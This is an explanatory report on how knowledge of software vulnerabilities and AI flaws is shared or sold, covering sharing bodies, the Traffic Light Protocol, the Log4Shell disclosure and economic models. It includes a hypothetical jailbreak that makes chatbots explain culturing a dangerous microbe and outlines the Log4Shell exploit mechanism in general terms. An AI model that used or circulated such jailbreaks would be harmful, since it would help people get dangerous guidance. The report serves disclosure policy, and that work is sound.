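# Sharing knowledge of AI vulnerabilities when threat analysis is sold

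## Who passes on knowledge of security flaws, and which parts are sold

Threat information is what defenders of computer systems tell one another about weaknesses in those systems and the attackers who exploit them. Most organisations discover very little of it themselves and hear of flaws from the software's maker, a government agency, other firms in their industry, or a security company they pay. People share similar information about artificial intelligence (AI) models, but this exchange is newer and far less organised. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting problems with AI and judged AI reporting to be decades behind software reporting.

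A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The usual remedy is a patch, which is corrected code that the maker issues and every user has to install. An indicator is a machine-readable trace of an attack, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Defenders load indicators into their monitoring tools, which raise an alarm when they detect one.

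An AI flaw is a weakness in an AI model or in a system built on one. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. A jailbreak that exists only in a researcher's notes is a flaw, but using it to hurt someone is an incident. Longpre and colleagues define "flaw" more broadly to include any behaviour that breaks an explicit or implicit policy on safety or security, whether or not anyone meant harm.

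AI models also find vulnerabilities in ordinary software, which are easy to confuse with flaws in the AI models themselves. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The order's description of the clearinghouse's work mentions only software vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*, officials intend to use AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find these vulnerabilities. The clearinghouse would handle a flaw that Mythos found in a web browser, but a jailbreak of Mythos itself would fall outside the order's description.

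### Three kinds of body

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership body for one sector, such as banking, health care or electricity. The first ones date from the late 1990s. A member that has seen an attack sends in the indicators and some account of what happened. The centre's staff check the report, usually remove the victim's name, compare it with what other members have seen, and send an alert to the members. Dues pay for much of this, and some centres have also received government money.

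A clearinghouse is a central body, usually run or paid for by government, that takes in reports of flaws from anyone who finds them. Its staff confirm each flaw, trace the makers whose products have it, and tell the makers first and the public later. Much of the public record comes from two taxpayer-funded US programmes: the CVE list, which gives each vulnerability a number, and the National Vulnerability Database, whose analysts add details, known as enrichment, such as a severity score and the products affected. Gold Eagle, the AI clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026, draws on existing federal authorities and resources, according to SecurityWeek. It has little power of its own. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) described it as a means of coordination that does not order companies to fix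 anything, and noted that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data.

A threat-intelligence company sells information about attackers and flaws to subscribers under licence. It gathers this information from software on its customers' machines, break-ins that customers hire it to investigate, and forums where criminals trade. Analysts work out who is attacking whom and how, and the company delivers their findings as written reports or a feed of indicators. Subscriptions pay the analysts' salaries, and the licence normally forbids subscribers to share the material because a report that circulates freely is hard to sell. These companies also publish a good deal of material for free, partly to attract customers.

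### Embargoes and labels

Until a patch is released, knowledge of a vulnerability can help the maker repair the product or help an attacker break into it. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The maker prepares a fix, and the two agree on a date after which either may publish. When many makers use the flawed component, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact all of them.

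An embargo is a promise to keep a flaw secret while its makers prepare a fix. It works best with few parties, because each additional maker who has to prepare a fix could leak the secret, and users remain unknowingly exposed until the slowest maker finishes. Finders therefore usually set a time limit, which also stops a maker from delaying indefinitely.

For information that is neither secret nor public, defenders use the Traffic Light Protocol. Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre established it in 1999, according to Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*. Since 2015 an international association of emergency teams, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), has looked after the standard. The source of a message puts a label on it, and the label sets how far a recipient may pass it on. Version 2.0,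 in FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, has four labels and one stricter variant:

| Label | Who may have the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients only, such as the people in the room at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | People in the organisation, and among its clients, who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through any public channel |
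| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

FIRST allows an "organization" to be as broad as the whole membership of a sharing body, so an amber message to an ISAC can reach every member. It defines "clients" as those who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. A security company may therefore pass an amber warning to paying customers who need it to protect themselves, but a hospital that is not a customer of any such company does not receive it. A recipient who wants to share the warning more widely than the label allows has to ask the source.

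FIRST did not design the Traffic Light Protocol to handle licensing terms, and a source may add its own restrictions. A paid report's contract can therefore restrict sharing much more than its label does.

### How word of Log4Shell travelled

Log4Shell was a vulnerability in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log what they do. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and security executives, gathered evidence from nearly 80 organisations and individuals for its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), which reconstructs what happened almost day by day.

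Volunteers maintain Log4j, a logging library, under the non-profit Apache Software Foundation, and developers have built it into thousands of other packages. Nobody keeps a list of who uses it. In 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data through a Java directory service while writing a log entry. The feature did not properly check where the data came from. An attacker who typed a lookup instruction into any text that a program would log, such as a user name, could make Log4j fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Speakers at the Black Hat security conference demonstrated attacks through this kind of lookup in 2016. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that an expert review could have caught the flaw when the feature was added, but that the volunteers lacked the resources for one.

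On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, emailed Apache a description of the flaw, a pointer to the faulty code and a working demonstration. The engineer, perhaps some colleagues, and a handful of people at Apache now knew about it. Apache considered an embargo impractical for such widely used software and started on a fix at once. Its volunteers work in public, so their proposed changes appeared on the project's pages on 29 and 30 November, the finished change on 5 December and a trial version on 6 December, all without a security advisory. An attentive reader could have worked out the flaw from these, but the organisations that ran Log4j had no reason to look. The Board later advised software projects to treat a visible code change like this as equivalent to publishing the flaw.

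The flaw stayed secret until 9 December, when the Alibaba engineer warned Apache that people were discussing it on WeChat. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly obscured screenshot of a working attack there. The Board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX, or someone connected with it, had reverse-engineered the trial version, but could not confirm this. The Board also found no evidence of attacks before 9 December, although one company had seen activity on 1 and 2 December that looked like someone testing the engineer's demonstration.

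Apache brought its release forward and published the corrected version on 10 December, with the identifier CVE-2021-44228. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 10.0, the highest severity. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert the same day. Many defenders already knew about the flaw from Twitter, and attackers knew about it too. One company saw a jump in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after publication, and within five days the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second.

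CISA opened a public list of affected products on 13 December and on 17 December gave federal civilian agencies two weeks to deal with the problem. The Chinese government said Alibaba informed China's industry ministry on 13 December, 19 days after its engineer had told Apache. Chinese rules require companies to report vulnerabilities in their own products to the ministry within two days. The Board worried that such a rule gives a government time to exploit flaws before anyone can patch them.

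Up to this point, a defender with no budget could have learned of the flaw and obtained the patch, the severity score and the list of products. Security companies added free advice within hours. Splunk published a way of detecting attacks on 9 December, CrowdStrike an analysis on 10 December and Microsoft a guide on 11 December. ISACs also published details for both their members and the general public. But defenders told the Board that the volume of alerts soon overwhelmed them, and Apache had to issue three more rounds of fixes before the end of the month as researchers found more flaws.

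Paid analysis mostly covered what severity scores leave out. A score of 10.0 is the same for every reader, so it can't show a particular hospital whether its own systems are exposed or what the attackers now using the flaw are after. Security companies sold some of their analysis of such questions through subscriptions and released some as free downloads, and individual companies did both. Members of CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that was then only months old, gave the agency 17 threat analyses days before publishing them, along with some material they never published. CISA drew on the unpublished material for its public guidance, so people who would never see the originals got some benefit from them. Companies may have held that material back for reasons other than sale, such as protecting a customer or a source.

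Paid sources did not have a full picture either. Security companies could offer the Board only anecdotal evidence of exploitation, and the Board found no authoritative source on how much had taken place in any industry or region. The information that took the most work to get was which of an organisation's thousands of programs contained Log4j. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response. Log4Shell is also an unusually favourable case for free information, because it was so well known that security companies wanted to be seen helping. Far fewer would volunteer to help with a flaw in an obscure factory controller.

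### Who would need to know about a jailbreak

Some flaws work on many AI models at once, and Longpre and colleagues single these out as an acute problem for reporting. For example, a university researcher might find a paragraph of odd-looking text that, when added to a request, makes one company's chatbot explain how to culture a dangerous microbe. She might then find that the same text works on the models of two rival companies.

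The developer of the first chatbot needs the most detail: the exact text, the version of the model, and whether the researcher reached it through the website, a programming interface or another firm's product. Many reporting forms ask only for the model's name. The two rivals need nearly the same information, because no shared library exists that one team can repair for everyone, as Apache did. They are unlikely to get it from the first developer. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, and recipients generally do not forward them by default. The researcher has to notify each company herself, using different forms with different rules about what counts.

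The next group is deployers, the organisations that put a model to use. A school that runs a tutoring service on the chatbot cannot retrain the model, but it can filter what pupils type or switch the service off for a week. It needs a warning and some way to recognise the attack, but probably not the full text. Other researchers would want the full text so they can test whether the developers' repairs also stop small variations of the attack. However, each copy sent to them could leak, and an attacker may need only that text.

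Given the microbe, government also has a claim to be told about flaws, though it is not obvious which office should receive the reports. Gold Eagle's remit is software. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told CyberScoop that officials could probably duplicate some existing channels for AI threats but still had much to learn about what kind of threats these are. China's two-day rule is a reminder that a government can use flaws as well as protect against them.

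The researcher might instead sell her paragraph to a company that collects jailbreaks. She would earn something for work that perhaps nobody else would fund, and the buyer would then decide who hears of it. Log4j went eight years without the expert review that could have caught its flaw, which is a reason to let people make a living looking for flaws. But a finished analysis costs almost nothing to copy, and a licence can keep it from a school or a volunteer project that needs it.

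## What economic models predict about sharing and selling

A finished warning about a security flaw is cheap to copy, and one firm can use it without using it up. It would usually do the most good if it went to everyone it could protect. But somebody has to pay for the work beforehand, and people who expect to get the result for free have little reason to contribute. Economists began formally modeling this problem for computer security in the early 2000s, when the first ISACs were a few years old and a few companies had just started paying people for vulnerabilities.

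### Why information is hard to sell

Buyers of information cannot tell what it is worth until they have it, and once they have it they no longer need to pay. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox and usually cite Arrow (1962), *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, as its source.

A researcher might try to sell a developer a paragraph of odd-looking text that makes chatbots explain how to culture a microbe. If she shows the developer the text to prove that it works, she has handed over everything she was selling. Running it on the developer's own chatbot is hardly safer, because the developer's logs would record the text. If she shows nothing, the developer has only her word that it works and will offer a low price.

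Sellers can partly solve this problem. Subscribers can decide whether to pay for next year's warnings based on last year's, and an intermediary trusted by both sides can test a flaw and report only whether it works. Neither method helps much if buyers still cannot judge quality after the sale, which is often the case with real threat feeds. When no attack follows a warning, it is hard to tell whether the warning prevented one or none was coming.

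Even with a licence to limit copying, a discoverer captures only part of what the information is worth, so economists traditionally concluded that too few people would do the work of finding it. Hirshleifer (1971) pointed out an opposing incentive. Superior information also gives its holder an advantage over people who lack it, and that advantage can be worth paying for even when society as a whole gains little. A harmful version of this occurs in security, where a company that sells protection can earn more when attackers hit people who haven't bought it.

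### Ten deployers and one warning

Suppose ten organisations have deployed the same AI model, and an analyst could write a warning that cuts each one's chance of a loss by 15 percentage points. Two are large and stand to lose 300 each, while the other eight are small and stand to lose 50 each. The warning is worth 45 to each large deployer (15% of 300) and 7.5 to each small one, or 150 to all ten. The analysis costs 60, which is well below 150 but more than any single deployer would pay, so nobody commissions it alone.

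A company could do the analysis and sell it. If it must charge everyone the same price, it has two sensible options. It can charge 45 and take in 90 from the two large deployers, or charge 7.5 and take in 75 from all ten. So it charges 45, which shuts out the eight small deployers even though serving them would cost it almost nothing.

| Arrangement | Who gets the warning | Seller's revenue | Seller's profit | Net benefit to all |
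|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 45 | The two large deployers | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| One price of 7.5 | All ten | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Prices fitted to each buyer's size | All ten | 150 | 90 | 90 |

The net benefit is the warning's value to its recipients minus the 60 it cost to produce. Selling the analysis at 45 is better than producing none, but it yields only a third of the benefit the warning could provide. Ten payments of 6 would cover the cost of the work and leave every deployer better off, so that cost is not what keeps the small deployers out.

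If the seller can set prices by buyer size, it charges large deployers 45 and small ones 7.5, and everyone gets the warning. The seller captures the entire gain of 90, so the deployers are no better off than without the warning. To price this way, the seller must know roughly what each buyer stands to lose and stop small customers from passing their cheap copies to large ones.

Some warnings also help attackers. Suppose that sharing a warning more widely makes a leak more likely, and that a leak causes all ten deployers to suffer their full loss, 1,000 in total. Including the eight small deployers adds 60 of protection, but also an expected loss of 1,000 multiplied by the increase in the chance of a leak. Including them is therefore worthwhile only if that increase is below 6 percentage points, or about 0.75 points for each small deployer. A large deployer is worth including if it adds less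 than 4.5 points, even if it is no better at keeping secrets, because its protection is worth six times as much.

A seller might not keep to that limit. If the extra chance were 10%, serving the eight would leave the group 40 worse off, but a seller that prices by size would still collect nearly 60 from them. The seller would bear none of the damage unless its customers could trace the leak.

Information sometimes leaks from sharing bodies. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) recounts that a security company, Next Generation Software Services, broke with the CERT Coordination Center in January 2003, accusing the center of passing the company's vulnerability reports to third parties. In another case, a hacker intercepted documents from the center and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

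The example leaves out a risk of sharing the warning with only a few deployers. Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017) observed in *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence* that attackers can take over the unpatched system of an outsider who never got the warning and use it against the trusted members who did. If a small deployer's machines connect to a large one's, the large deployer has its own reason to want the warning passed on, and the 6% limit is too strict. A leak hardly matters if the warning is no use to attackers, as with a list of addresses they have already abandoned.

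### What happens when two firms pool what they know

The ten deployers could also do without a seller and pool what each learns, as members of an ISAC do. The problem then is free-riding, or taking information from the pool while contributing little or nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, worked out how it arises between just two firms.

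Each firm has one set of data to protect. Firm 1 stands to lose L₁ if someone breaks in, and it spends x₁ on security. Firm 2 spends x₂ and passes on a fraction θ₂ of what that spending has taught it, where 0 is silence and 1 is full disclosure. Firm 1's chance of a breach, P₁, falls as it spends more and as it receives more from firm 2, with diminishing returns to both. It chooses x₁ to keep its expected loss plus its spending as low as possible:

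P₁(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out rivalry. Neither firm gains when the other suffers a breach, and sharing costs nothing in itself.

The analysis first assumes that some authority can enforce sharing. In the simplest case, knowledge from a partner replaces a firm's own spending one for one. Suppose two firms would each spend 100 alone, and a rule makes each share half of what it learns. Each then spends about 67 and receives the equivalent of 33 from the other, so both are as secure as before.

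Outside that simple case, sharing can raise or lower security. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which a firm that receives shared information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still comes out ahead because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses. Customers whose data it holds might be worse off, and the model counts their losses only if the firm has to bear them.

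Enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total cost, but the two firms still spend too little in total because neither counts the benefit its spending brings to the other. In another of the paper's examples, they spend about 13 when about 15 would be best. The firm that shares more of what it learns spends too little, while the other spends slightly too much.

Once the firms are free to choose how much to share, they stop sharing. In the example where each firm spends 67, if firm 1 stops sharing while firm 2 still shares half, firm 2 gets nothing from its partner and has to spend the full 100. Half of that reaches firm 1, which can cut its own spending from 67 to 50. Firm 2 can reason the same way, and when neither shares, each is back to spending 100. A firm that shares allows its partner to spend less, and so has less to learn from its partner. Strictly, a firm whose partner shares nothing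 neither gains nor loses by sharing in this model, but then even a small effort, such as an afternoon spent writing a report, is enough to stop it from sharing.

Gordon and colleagues proposed a remedy in which the sharing body charges each member for the losses that other members actually suffer. It also pays each member a fixed subsidy equal to the losses the others would be expected to suffer if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. If they do, charges and subsidies cancel out on average, but a firm that withholds a warning is charged for the resulting breach. The body would have to verify every member's losses and know how each member's spending affects its risk. Firms that are reluctant to admit to a breach are unlikely to disclose that much. The paper also mentions simpler incentives, such as subsidies tied to how much a member shares, and warns that a badly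 designed one could reward breaches.

### When the two firms are competitors

Competition would seem to make sharing even less likely, yet Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result by looking at customers. They modelled two firms that sell similar products. Each first chooses how much to spend on security, t, and what fraction of its security information to share, s. Then both set prices. Demand for firm 1's product shifts by

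t₁ − k·t₂ + d·s₂t₂ − g₁

Firm 1 attracts customers when it spends more (t₁) and loses some when its rival spends more (k·t₂, where k is less than 1). The rival's sharing also makes firm 1 look safer, because customers know that the two firms are working together, and d measures how much customers care about this. The last term, g₁, is the business that firm 1 loses when news of its breaches leaks out. It grows as firm 1 shares more and shrinks as the rival shares more, because some worried customers then leave the rival for firm 1.

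If d is large enough, sharing by one firm encourages the other to share and spend more. Economists call choices that reinforce each other strategic complements. In Gordon and colleagues' model, a partner's knowledge replaces a firm's own spending, so the two papers reach opposite conclusions. Gal-Or and Ghose also found more sharing among larger firms and in more competitive industries. Sharing strengthens the rival's product, the rival raises its price, and the firm that shared can then raise its own. Firms facing intense price competition value this most, which is why they share more. Despite the higher prices, total welfare, for customers and firms combined, is higher with sharing than without.

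Left to themselves, the firms share less than would be best for society. A sharing centre that set the levels to maximise its members' joint profits would do better but still fall short, because it would ignore part of the benefit to customers. Gal-Or and Ghose warn that customers could end up worse off if members used such a centre to fix prices. They also found that a firm that commits to sharing before its rival joins will share more than it would if both decided at once, because it knows the rival will follow. This is an argument for getting one prominent company to commit first.

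Part of the hopeful result comes from the assumptions. Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the gain from sharing a little more outweighs the cost of leaks when firms share nothing, and that the cost outweighs the gain when they share everything, so in the model firms share some knowledge but not all of it. If customers react badly to sharing (a negative d), neither firm shares anything. The case for sharing is also weaker if shared knowledge lowers a rival's cost on every unit it sells, because the rival can then undercut the firm that helped it.

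The two papers therefore differ mostly over whether customers notice that a company shares information. Gal-Or and Ghose had in mind large corporations that buy security products from members of the information technology industry's ISAC. A corporation choosing a firewall plausibly cares whether its maker exchanges information with others. A hospital's patients are unlikely to know whether it belongs to a sharing centre, so Gordon and colleagues' gloomier account probably fits the hospital better. Customers who hear that two rival chatbot developers exchange jailbreaks might trust both of them more, or might start to worry about both.

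### A company that buys flaws against a free clearinghouse

Gordon and colleagues, and Gal-Or and Ghose, both wrote about firms that share what they already know. Kannan and Telang (2005), in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, asked who should pay for finding flaws and who should be told about them. The company iDefense had started paying finders for vulnerabilities and passing the information to its subscribers. Kannan and Telang compared that kind of business with a free clearinghouse like the CERT Coordination Center, which paid finders nothing and warned everyone.

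In the model, a product has one vulnerability, and a well-meaning finder and an attacker race to discover it. Each has some chance of finding it without trying and can improve the odds by working harder, at a rising cost. A single company dominates the market, pays the finder a reward, and charges subscribers a fee. An attack would cause many users small losses and a few users very large ones.

Paying the finder more also reduces the attacker's effort, because the finder works harder and the attacker is less likely to find the vulnerability first. But putting the company's most profitable price into Kannan and Telang's equations shows that only a third of users subscribe. These users have the most to lose and account for about 70% of the possible damage, much as the two large deployers do in the example above.

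The outcome depends heavily on what the company does with the flaw after warning its subscribers. Kannan and Telang considered an unregulated company that then leaks the flaw. Attackers use it against everyone who didn't subscribe, which makes a subscription worth more and lets the company raise its fee. A regulated company is not allowed to leak flaws. The fourth possibility is a publicly funded clearinghouse that pays finders and warns everyone free of charge.

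The table uses the values that Kannan and Telang used for their graphs, with no chance that anyone finds the flaw without trying. The units are arbitrary. Users' loss includes subscription fees. Total loss excludes the fees, because they only move money from users to the company, but includes the expected cost of rewards.

| Who handles the flaw | Reward to finder | Chance that the attacker is first | Users' loss | Total loss |
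|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free clearinghouse, no rewards | 0 | 42% | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Company that may leak | 7.9 | 22% | 19.0 | 15.7 |
| Company that may not leak | 1.7 | 37% | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| Public clearinghouse that pays rewards | 6.4 | 25% | 8.4 | 10.8 |

The company that may leak pays finders the most and does the most to hold back the attacker, yet users do worst under it. The free clearinghouse receives no reports in this case, so users would be better off with neither organization than with the company. Kannan and Telang found exceptions only within a narrow range of values. A ban on leaking removes most of the harm but also most of the reward for finders, because a subscription is then worth less and the company has less to spend.

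The company barred from leaking does better than the clearinghouse that pays no rewards only if volunteers seldom find flaws. With the same values, its advantage disappears once the chance of finding the flaw without trying exceeds about 12%. Above that, the clearinghouse gets enough reports without paying for them, and it shares them with everyone. The public clearinghouse that pays rewards does best on both measures until volunteers report so often that there is no point in paying them. Kannan and Telang thought that public credit for finders might partly replace payment.

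The result about leaks is only as believable as the assumption that a company would really leak. Kannan and Telang noted that no American law at the time made a company liable for leaking. Their evidence that companies would be tempted was a belief within the trade that security firms scare people into buying, which is much weaker than a documented leak. They also acknowledged that a company might choose not to leak. Their model includes only one race, so a company that leaks has no reputation to lose. A real company needs finders to keep selling to it, and some would stop if they knew it leaked. The comparison with the public clearinghouse also has a weakness. It assumes that the government aims to minimise total loss and can work out the right reward, so the case for paying finders and warning everybody is stronger than the case for having any particular office do it.

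### Dealing with the same people again

Members of a sharing centre also deal with each other repeatedly, which offers a way to prevent free-riding without charges or subsidies. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) models sharing as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each firm prefers to withhold information whatever the others do, but all of them prefer everyone disclosing to no one disclosing.

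Suppose ten firms each gain 5 from every other firm that discloses, and a firm that discloses loses 20 in staff time and reputation. If all ten disclose, each gains 45 from the other nine and loses 20, which leaves it with 25. If only one firm keeps quiet, it gets 45. If all keep quiet, each gets nothing. When there is only one round, every firm keeps quiet. But if the rounds go on indefinitely, and the others would respond to one silence by never sharing again, a firm that keeps quiet gains an extra 20 now and gives up 25 in every later round. It does better to disclose if it values a gain in the next round at more than about 44% of the same gain today.

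That calculation assumes that everyone can see who kept quiet, but a firm can usually hide a breach. Naghizadeh and Liu therefore added an outside monitor, such as a government body or research group, that publicly rates each firm's honesty and sometimes gets it wrong. They proved that sufficiently patient firms can still sustain almost full disclosure. In their two-firm illustration, a poor rating for one firm lowers its expected future payoff and raises the other's, so that both firms don't suffer when one is suspected of keeping quiet. Honest firms still get punished occasionally, but the penalties can be milder when the monitor is more accurate.

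With three or more firms, the members can report their suspicions of one another instead of relying on a monitor. Naghizadeh and Liu arranged the rewards so that a firm's report affects only what happens to the others, which gives it no reason to lie. But it also has no reason to tell the truth unless the firms' observations are related closely enough for one report to be checked against another.

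Proofs of this kind show that cooperation is possible but not that it is likely. The same firms could also share nothing indefinitely, since no firm gains by being the only one to share. Naghizadeh and Liu treat monitoring as free and do not calculate how patient firms would have to be at a given level of monitoring accuracy. Reputation restrains a company that sells information in much the same way, and depends just as much on someone noticing misconduct. This can be difficult to trace, and even the Cyber Safety Review Board could not confirm how word of Log4Shell got out.

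If a centre rates members by how many indicators they send, a member can score well by forwarding raw output from its monitoring tools. In *Beyond Free Riding*, Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017) regarded this as a hidden form of free-riding and proposed scoring contributions by quality. Their score combines whether an indicator is correct, whether it matters to the other members, how useful its details are for detecting attacks, and how much it differs from what those members have already seen. They tested the score on antivirus companies' labels for malicious files, and it identified contributors who sent a lot of poor material.

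But the scoring depends on a trusted reference set, which someone has to pay to build and maintain. An indicator that isn't in the set gets a score predicted by machine learning from similar ones. The first report of a new kind of attack is therefore the hardest to score, though it may be the most valuable report a member ever sends. Mohaisen and colleagues also trace some free-riding to fear that the pool itself will leak, which better scoring doesn't address.

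### The numbers the models leave open

These models show which way a change pushes and under what conditions. They don't show how large the effects are, and in several of them the outcome depends on that. In the example of the ten deployers, the seller shuts out the small ones because it earns 90 that way and would earn only 75 by charging the low price. If each small deployer had stood to lose a little over 60 instead of 50, or if there had been eleven small deployers instead of eight, the low price would have earned the seller more, and every deployer would have had the warning. The 6% limit on leaks is just as sensitive to the numbers chosen, and theory can't establish how often a warning leaks when it goes to eight more organisations.

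The published models' predictions also depend on how people behave. In Kannan and Telang's model, the choice between a company and an unpaid clearinghouse depends on how often people report flaws without being paid. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share only if customers reward them for it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledged that the data available in 2003 were mostly anecdotal, and they called for rigorous studies of what members of sharing bodies do. Their best figures came from a trade magazine's 2002 survey, in which fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after a security incident and about 48% said they told no one.

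## Measurements of paid, free and shared threat feeds

The indicators in threat feeds are mostly internet addresses, domains (the names of websites and servers) and file fingerprints. Some feeds are free to anyone, communities of defenders share others, and threat-intelligence companies (vendors) sell the rest. The most detailed measurements of what these feeds contain use data from 2013 to 2020. Research from 2025 and 2026 adds evidence on what vendors pass to one another and how often public sources reported on known attacks.

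### Coverage, accuracy and timeliness

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea leaves*, defined measures for comparing public and commercial feeds. Coverage is the share of relevant threats that a feed contains. Accuracy is the share of its entries that belong there. Timeliness, which they called latency, is how soon an indicator appears in the feed. A subscriber whose feed has poor coverage will miss attacks. An inaccurate feed will cause false alarms or, if the subscriber's firewall blocks everything on the list, cut staff off from legitimate websites.

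To calculate coverage or accuracy, a researcher needs ground truth, which here means a complete and correct list of what attackers are using. Nobody has one. Overlap is much easier to measure because it takes only two feeds. The share of feed A's indicators that also appear in feed B is

|A ∩ B| / |A|

or the number of indicators in both feeds divided by the number in A. Dividing by the number in B instead can give a very different answer.

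Li and colleagues collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and 8 of file fingerprints between December 2017 and July 2018. These came from public lists, a closed exchange run by Facebook, and two inexpensive paid services. Most indicators appeared in only one feed, including 73% of the addresses listed for scanning the internet, 88% of those listed for guessing passwords, and more than 97% of those in the other four categories, such as spam and malware servers. Results were similar in data from 2016.

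For scanning, Li and colleagues could approximate ground truth with a network telescope, a large block of unused internet addresses. Nobody has a reason to contact these addresses, so a machine that tries many of them is probably scanning the whole internet. The telescope at the University of California, San Diego, covers more than 16 million addresses, and in three months of 2018 it recorded 20.7 million scanning machines. The scanning feeds together contained fewer than 2% of them. The feeds contained only about 10% even of the machines that had tried more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

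The feeds in this category therefore had both low overlap and poor coverage, although many of the machines they missed may not matter much. As Li and colleagues pointed out, a machine that probes the whole internet for decades-old flaws is less important to a subscriber than one that targets the subscriber's industry. A telescope is unlikely to detect such targeted machines.

They tested accuracy by looking for entries that were plainly wrong or would cause trouble if a subscriber blocked them. Twelve of the 47 address feeds contained reserved addresses, which should never appear on the public internet, and the feeds from one paid service contained more than 100 of these. Some feeds listed addresses belonging to Dropbox or GitHub. These checks catch only gross errors, so they give an upper limit on a feed's accuracy. On timeliness, the typical scanning feed listed an address one to three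 days after the telescope first saw it, and the slowest took almost nine. Larger feeds were not reliably faster or more accurate than smaller ones.

### Inside two expensive feeds

Li and colleagues could not study the most expensive feeds, whose licences bar subscribers from sharing the data even with researchers. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, gained access to data from two of the leading vendors when one of the researchers became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. The intern analysed the data on the organisation's premises and gave the other researchers only aggregate results. In return for access, the researchers agreed not to name the organisation or the vendors, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same data.

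The two vendors supplied 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. Each divided its material into 5 to 10 packages on topics such as espionage or the financial industry. The organisation bought 3 to 5 packages on the same topics from each vendor.

Bouwman and colleagues first compared what the vendors knew about the same attackers. Each vendor has its own names for attacker groups, so one vendor's Deep Panda may be another's APT19. The researchers matched the names using a public list kept by Florian Roth, a security researcher, and found 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators linked to a group appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type of indicator. The highest overlap for any group was 21%, for internet addresses.

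A mistake in matching the names would compare two different groups and make the overlap look too low. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), a study of public records on attacker groups, warns of the same risk. Bouwman and colleagues could not check Roth's list independently, but they argued that other specialists would probably have corrected any errors in such a well-known source.

They then compared the vendors' complete sets of indicators over five months in late 2018, along with a month of data from four free lists. To maximize the chance of finding overlap, they chose free lists that other free sources often reuse or that collect indicators from published reports. They also treated an indicator as valid for 360 days, whereas Li and colleagues had used 30.

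| Comparison | Share of indicators in both |
|---|---|
| Internet addresses linked to the same 22 groups, 2013–2018 | 2.8% on average |
| Domains linked to the same groups | 4.0% on average |
| File fingerprints linked to the same groups | 2.5% on average |
| Vendor 1's indicators that vendor 2 also had, late 2018 | 13.0% |
| Vendor 2's indicators that vendor 1 also had, late 2018 | 1.3% |
| Vendor 1's indicators that any free list had | about 0.9% |
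| Vendor 2's indicators that any free list had | about 0.3% |

The 44 shared indicators were 13.0% of vendor 1's set and 1.3% of vendor 2's, so the sets held about 340 and 3,400 indicators respectively. Even if vendor 2 had found everything vendor 1 found, the overlap would have been only about 10% of vendor 2's set. A customer of vendor 2 who added vendor 1's feed would get about 300 new indicators, while a customer of vendor 1 who added vendor 2's would get more than 3,300.

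The free lists held 187,996 indicators, of which 3 also appeared in vendor 1's paid set and 10 in vendor 2's. But the free lists contained only IP addresses, so they could not have matched any domains or file fingerprints in the paid sets.

The vendors also found the shared indicators at very different times. Vendor 1 had 16 of them first, by an average of 45 days, and vendor 2 had the other 28 first. The average delay was more than a month, a long time to wait for a warning about a skilled attacker. Bouwman and colleagues say this comparison covers 2013 to 2018, but 16 and 28 add up to the 44 indicators shared in late 2018. If the delays come only from those five months, the average excludes any longer delay. The free lists were first with 8 of the 13 indicators they shared with a vendor, but 13 is too few to show which source is generally faster.

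### Poor coverage or different specialities

Bouwman and colleagues took the low overlap as a sign of poor coverage. If each vendor has hundreds or thousands of indicators that the other lacks, both must be missing a lot.

Biologists use similar reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish appear in a second. Vendor 2 found 13% of vendor 1's indicators. If it also found 13% of all indicators, the total would be about 26,000, of which vendor 1 had only 1.3%.

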